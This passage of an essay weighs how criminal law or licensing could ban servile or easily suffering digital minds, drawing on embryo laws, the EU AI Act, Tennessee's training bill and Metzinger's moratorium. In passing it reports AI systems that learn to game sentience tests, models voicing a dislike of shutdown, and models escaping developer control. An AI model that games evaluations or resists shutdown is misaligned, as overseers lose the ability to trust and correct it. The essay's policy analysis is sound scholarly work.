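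Publishing a model's weights is the step most like embryo transfer. A known company usually publishes them openly, and until then it can control every copy. Afterwards, no authority can take the copies back. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release technically ready, so the obstacles are political and economic. But researchers depend on open weights to study how models work, and Maiya and colleagues could not have published their retrained models if the originals had been closed.

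The EU is more lenient at this step. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both are below the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. The exemption encourages research and openness, but a similar one for digital minds would relax record-keeping for those that are easiest to copy.

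A release gate would also come too late for models that are already public. If one of them could support a digital mind, anyone with suitable hardware could already try to design such a mind. If a digital mind would require a more capable model than any yet published, a government could still act before that model's release to keep its weights from spreading.

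## Would a ban on certain minds be better enforced by criminal law or by licensing?

Licensing would probably work better against companies, because a regulator can refuse a design without proving that it would produce a mind. A government would still need a criminal offence for people who never apply for a licence. How well either works also depends on the kind of mind the government wants to prevent.

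A ban might target minds built to want only to serve. For example, a company might retrain a published model so that its only wish is to please its owner. Some philosophers compare this to raising a child to enjoy slavery. Others think the company wrongs nobody if the model gets everything it wants.

Another is a mind built so that it suffers easily. Suppose a robotics laboratory speeds up a system's learning by giving it strong warning signals that it cannot switch off or ignore. The researchers do not want it to suffer, but if it has experiences, many of them may be bad. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) warned in *Artificial Suffering* that companies might find unavoidable suffering attractive if it made AI systems learn faster.

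### What a statute would have to define

A law against servile minds would have to define "want". The legislature could define it by conduct, such as giving up every other aim, including the system's own continued operation, whenever the owner asks. Officials could test for that without deciding whether the system feels anything.

The word "only" is harder to get right, because a developer could escape the ban by training in one harmless extra preference, such as a taste for jazz. If the legislature wrote "mainly" instead, the ban would cover nearly every commercial assistant, because developers train them to be helpful.

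A law against minds that suffer easily has to define suffering. Metzinger proposed four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must be negative, meaning that it wants them to end. And it must be unable to see those states as mere representations, so that it cannot distance itself from them. If he is right, a system that lacks any one of these cannot suffer, though he does not claim that a system meeting all four must suffer.

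A legislature could use this by letting developers prove that one condition is missing, but a court would then be ruling on a philosophical theory that many experts reject. A robot that keeps track of its own position and battery has a model of itself in some sense, and the court would have to decide whether that model was conscious. Metzinger says that science has no theory of consciousness yet. He also describes a "metric problem", which is that nobody knows what the smallest units of suffering are, so nobody can say how much would count as suffering "easily".

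The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a looser standard in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A regulator could apply this standard and publish a list of candidates, much like the "moratorium list" that Caulfield wanted for reproductive technology. A criminal court would struggle to apply the standard, because a developer could not know in advance what a judge would find irresponsible to ignore.

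Cloning is easier to ban than certain kinds of minds would be. Lo and his co-authors could define a clone by the result, because a laboratory can compare DNA. Nobody can compare a computer system's experiences with anything, so if a law banned systems with certain experiences, enforcers would have no way to identify them.

### What would prove a breach?

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch notes that researchers have no reliable tests for sentience in AI. In his book he adds that a test could stop working once people knew about it, because a developer, or the system itself during training, could learn which behaviour counts as evidence and produce or avoid it. He calls this the gaming problem.

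Developers might have commercial reasons to hide evidence that a system has a banned kind of mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, reports a suggestion that companies may train their systems not to express desires for rights. If the law punished developers whose models complained of pain, the cheapest way to comply would be to train the models not to complain.

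Even a fairly good test would give weak proof. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 systems can suffer, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.1 × 990 = 99

share of flags that are correct = 9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8 per cent

No court should convict on a test result that is wrong eleven times in twelve. A regulator could still reasonably use the test to decide which systems to inspect, or to refuse permission until the developer explained the result. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, argue that precaution favours tolerating more false alarms. Their argument supports refusing permission, which the regulator can reverse, but not sending someone to prison.

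A criminal statute would therefore do better to leave experience out of the offence. Under Australia's cloning law, for example, it is no defence that the clone could never have survived. A law on digital minds could likewise rule out the defence that the system felt nothing. The prosecutor would then have to prove only what the accused did and intended.

### Intent, training method or behaviour

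Of these, intent is the best element for a crime. A company that wants a servile model will usually write down the character it wants, and prosecutors can show that document to a jury. Intent also distinguishes people who set out to build a forbidden mind from those who built one by accident.

Its weakness is that accidents may be common. Caviola and Saad's respondents were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work. The robotics laboratory in the example was only trying to make learning faster. A law could cover such cases by punishing recklessness, as Australia does for anyone who places an edited embryo in a woman. But the prosecutor would then have to show that the researchers knew of a substantial risk, and experts disagree about how large the risk is.

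A training method is easier to prove, because it can be shown from a developer's records without arguing about the state of mind of the developer or the system. The law could, for example, forbid warning signals that exceed a set strength and that the system cannot turn down. But a list of methods goes out of date, and a system that does not suffer might use the same method as one that does. A regulator can correct the list more quickly than a legislature can.

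Observed behaviour reveals by-products that the other two elements do not, such as the dislike of being shut down that Chua and colleagues' models expressed without being trained to. But it is the easiest element to manipulate, so it works better as a reason to investigate than as the basis for a crime.

### Tennessee's attempt to make training a felony

In December 2025 Becky Massey, a Tennessee state senator, filed a bill that would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. Those listed in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) include encouraging suicide or homicide, giving emotional support in open-ended conversation, acting as a companion, acting as "a sentient human" in a way that would make someone feel they could form a friendship with the AI, and simulating a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

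Each breach would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, longer than any penalty for edited embryos in the six countries compared earlier. Anyone harmed could also have sued for their losses or a fixed $150,000, and a judge could have ordered the developer to retrain the system.

The bill was meant to protect users, not digital minds, but it shows how hard such a ban is to draft. In criminal law, "knowingly" normally covers a result that a person is reasonably certain they will cause. A company that trains a general assistant knows that it will comfort some lonely people, so the word would have done little to narrow the offence. The National Law Review published lawyers' criticism that the bill would make routine features of nearly every major chatbot a serious felony, and that reading fits the text.

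The bill would also have treated the two minds discussed here oddly. It would have banned a warm, eager servant but probably allowed a cold, obedient one, and it would have affected a suffering system only if the system seemed human.

The enacted law dropped the felony and only orders the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) to study AI and report by 31 January 2027. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms that the original bill "would have made it a felony" to train AI in such ways. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the Senate passed an amended version by 27 votes to 0 on 23 April 2026, and the House passed its own by 88 to 0 the same day. The Senate then accepted the House's changes by 26 to 4, and the governor signed the Act on 22 May.

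Apart from a study, the only chatbot bill Tennessee enacted that session bars AI from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional. Even this bill raised the question of who should be responsible for a model's conduct. According to LexBlog, Senator Bo Watson worried that the phrase "develops or deploys" could apply to developers separately from the businesses that use their systems, and could stifle innovation.

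### Two minds under six kinds of law

Suppose each of the six countries copied its embryo law for digital minds, treating training like embryo editing and public release like embryo transfer.

| Model | The mind that only wants to serve | The mind that suffers easily |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: a crime to do it knowingly, with no licences | Catches the company if someone reports it, since its written instructions prove knowledge | Probably misses the laboratory, which can say it did not know the system could suffer |
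| Australia: intent for the maker, recklessness at the last step, licensed research | Catches the company, and inspectors may find the instructions | Misses the maker; may catch a firm that releases the system despite warning signs |
| China: a crime only at the last step, in "serious" circumstances | Nothing happens until release, when a judge decides whether it is serious | Nothing happens while the laboratory keeps the system to itself |
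| Japan: notify the government and wait | Officials can stop the plan, and hiding it is a crime | Officials can stop the plan if they see the danger in the method |
| Britain: a licence for each step, and a list of what is permitted | The regulator refuses, and training without a licence is a crime | The regulator refuses unless the list includes the method |
| United States: the regulator may not accept applications | No effect, because AI developers need no approval to begin with | No effect, for the same reason |

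The first five models could all, in principle, stop the servant. Only the British and Japanese models have much chance of stopping the suffering system, because they require the laboratory to describe its method to an official before it starts, and the official does not have to prove that anyone meant harm. China's model is especially weak here because any suffering would happen during training and testing, before the offence began.

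The British licensing model would be hard to apply to AI, though, because making a human embryo takes a specialised laboratory, whereas one chip could retrain a small model in about a day. If every retraining needed a licence, students and small firms would have to apply for permission to do ordinary work, and the regulator could not read all the applications. A government would probably have to license only the largest developers and rely on a briefly worded criminal ban for everyone else, accepting that it would rarely detect a breach on a private computer.

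A country could improve its odds of enforcing a ban by also making it a crime to sell, advertise or publish the forbidden kind of system, as Canada does for edited babies. That would help more against digital servants, which companies would want to sell, than against a system that suffers in a laboratory.

Remedies are also awkward. Tennessee's bill would have let a judge order retraining until the system complied. That is sensible for a chatbot that harms users. But if the servant were a digital mind, retraining would rewrite the desires of the being the law was meant to protect, which some people would regard as a second wrong. Refusing a licence avoids this problem because the mind does not exist yet.

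### What governments had enacted or proposed by late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known outright bans on uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited practices such as social scoring, inferring workers' emotions in most circumstances, and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.4 billion.

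The Act's ban on manipulation applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so regulators do not always have to prove intent. Similar wording could help against digital minds created by accident, if anyone could measure whether a system had become one. But the Act's bans cover selling, supplying and using a system, not training it, and they protect people. Caviola and Saad note that the Act does not mention digital minds.

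The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers resemble the HFEA's powers to inspect clinics and suspend licences, except that a developer needs no permission to begin. The Commission could not easily use them against either of the two minds, because the Act's "systemic risks" are dangers to the public.

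Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. This ban on development therefore depends on intent, but the attorney general enforces it with civil penalties of up to $200,000 per breach, not prison. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in testing, but it does not require an audit. New York City requires yearly independent audits, but only for bias in automated hiring tools.

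Congress had passed no general AI law by early November 2026, although several drafts would let the government stop the release of a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable precautions. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte produced a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

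A third draft comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The lawyer Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

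That threshold would never apply to a servile or suffering mind, because it covers only harm to people and property. The procedure could still be useful for regulating such minds. Requiring a judge to approve each refusal protects developers from a regulator with too much discretion, and that protection matters more when the regulator is acting on uncertain evidence about what a mind experiences.

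No country seems to license AI development the way Britain licenses work on embryos. China comes closest, because most companies there must pass a security assessment and register their models with the internet regulator before offering the public a text or image generator. The rules exempt systems that developers do not release to the public.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that the United States needs licensing because liability law assumes that companies can pay for harm afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. This is Shavell's argument for regulating in advance. The article also claims that the country has no legal authority to halt a dangerous model, which is slightly overstated. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, American export controls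 stopped access to two Anthropic models from 12 June 2026 until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Officials used a law written for another purpose, as the FDA did with cloning. But export controls are a poor basis for regulating mind design because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners.

### A moratorium on artificial consciousness

The best-known proposal for a ban on digital minds is Metzinger's call for a worldwide halt until 2050 to all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He had made the argument for years before his 2021 paper, including in a 2017 lecture at the European Parliament, and Fernandez and colleagues trace the proposal to a policy paper he co-wrote in 2015.

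He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness could cause an enormous and irreversible increase, he says, because conscious systems might one day outnumber people. He also argues that nobody can calculate the risk without a theory of consciousness, so researchers should study suffering first. Governments could then lift the ban early, narrow it or extend it. He admits that this research might produce the first artificial suffering.

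Metzinger's words "knowingly risks" would cause trouble in a criminal statute. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 at 20 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that any developer who knew of the survey and then trained a larger model knowingly took the risk. If a court agreed, the wording would cover most of the AI industry. The developer could reply that an informal guess by 67 people is not knowledge, but if that defence succeeded, the wording would cover little beyond projects that announce their aim.

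Fernandez and colleagues would begin by having governments and funders refuse money to research whose stated goal is conscious AI, leaving the scope and timing of a wider ban for later work. A funding ban is easy to administer, but American embryo policy suggests a side effect. Without public grants, the most sensitive embryo research moved to private laboratories with less supervision. Fernandez and colleagues also mention a scientist's worry that private developers might hide evidence of consciousness to avoid regulation.

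*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposed moratorium is unsound as he formulated it and rests on a category error, a confusion about what kind of thing something is. If machines cannot suffer, a moratorium prevents no suffering and blocks useful research. This objection is much weaker against a ban on a few designs, which would block little research if it turned out to be unnecessary.

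In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked experts about a shorter moratorium, lasting until 2040. They surveyed 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise. Sixty-five rated the idea from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median was 5, the mean was 5.1 and the most common answer was 6. Eight people thought a moratorium would be bad.

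Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore feasibility and enforcement, so their results are little evidence of whether a ban would work. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important. The general public may hold similar views, though. Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 61.5 per cent of American adults supported banning the development of sentient AI.

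Supporters of the moratorium argued that it would give scientists time to understand consciousness and governments time to build institutions. They thought people would give up little, since AI systems that feel nothing would still be available. It might also slow AI development overall, which many supporters would welcome for safety reasons.

The strongest argument against a temporary ban is that computers would keep improving while it lasted, so when it ended developers might create huge numbers of digital minds at once, before anyone had learned from a few. A ban might also push the work underground or into countries that did not join. Some feared that a temporary ban would become permanent and prevent the creation of minds whose lives would be good.

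The embryo laws support some of these fears more than others. Zhang took his work to Mexico, where enforcement was weaker. Congress has renewed its supposedly temporary rider for more than ten years, which supports the worry about permanence. But embryo research continued under most of the bans on births, so scientists kept learning. A ban on only two kinds of mind would also let research continue. Birch similarly favours banning particular types of laboratory-grown brain tissue over banning the whole field.

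### How brain emulation could get round a ban

A narrow ban is easier to evade. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s, and governments respond by banning any system more advanced than GPT-7, the leading model of 2030. Developers obey the ban but keep improving models of the permitted size.

By 2080, researchers have found another route, whole-brain emulation, which means copying the causal structure of a brain in a computer. OpenMind, a company that has already emulated flies, mice and monkeys, builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. This is lawful because, by the ban's benchmarks, the research involves nothing more advanced than GPT-7. Emma goes through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think coherently, and she plausibly has experiences for part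 of that time.

The governments in the story wanted to prevent disasters, so they made no mistake by their own standards. But a ban meant to prevent suffering would fail in the same way if it set a ceiling on ability. Birch warns against treating intelligence as a sign of sentience, and gives the example of an emulated animal brain that might feel a great deal without doing anything impressive. Emma is more likely to be conscious than the models the ban stopped, because she works much more like a person.

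The loophole resembles the one that the High Court found in 2001 in Britain's embryo law, whose definition of an embryo assumed fertilisation. Japan's remedy would help, since officials could add brain emulation to the list once they saw it coming, and in Bradley and Saad's story they would have had decades of warning. A British-style list of permitted systems would be safer, because OpenMind would have needed approval even if nobody had thought about emulation when the law was passed. But the law would have to define the licensed activity broadly enough to include copying a brain into software, since a licensing requirement for "training large language models" would not cover Emma.

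### Is human cloning a good precedent?

People who want a long pause in AI development often point to human cloning. Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, even though many governments do little to look for offenders. Perhaps a strong taboo could hold back AI as well.

Sceptics answer that cloning never attracted companies with large budgets, whereas several already compete to build advanced AI and expect enormous profits. Most people also find a cloned child more disturbing than a chatbot. Anyone who has a finished model can copy it, so a single success could defeat the ban. The chips used for AI also run video games and other software that nobody wants to forbid.

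The history of other technologies gives the optimists some support. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case, people gave up or delayed something potentially worth billions of dollars. Social norms worked best when enforceable rules backed them, and small scientific communities had a lot of influence early on. But such norms can break quickly. After one journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

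AI Impacts is cautious about applying this to AI, partly because it is harder to tell what a data centre is doing than to recognise a nuclear power station. An AI company can also collect much of the value itself, while the benefits of nuclear power are spread across the public.

The sceptics are right that the absence of human clones is weak evidence that bans work, given how hard cloning is, but their doubts are less convincing for some kinds of digital mind. A company has little reason to want a product that suffers, unless suffering improves learning, so a taboo backed by a modest penalty might prevent most deliberate cases. However, AI companies are already trying to sell something close to a tireless servant that wants nothing for itself, so a ban on such minds would face commercial pressure that cloning bans never did.
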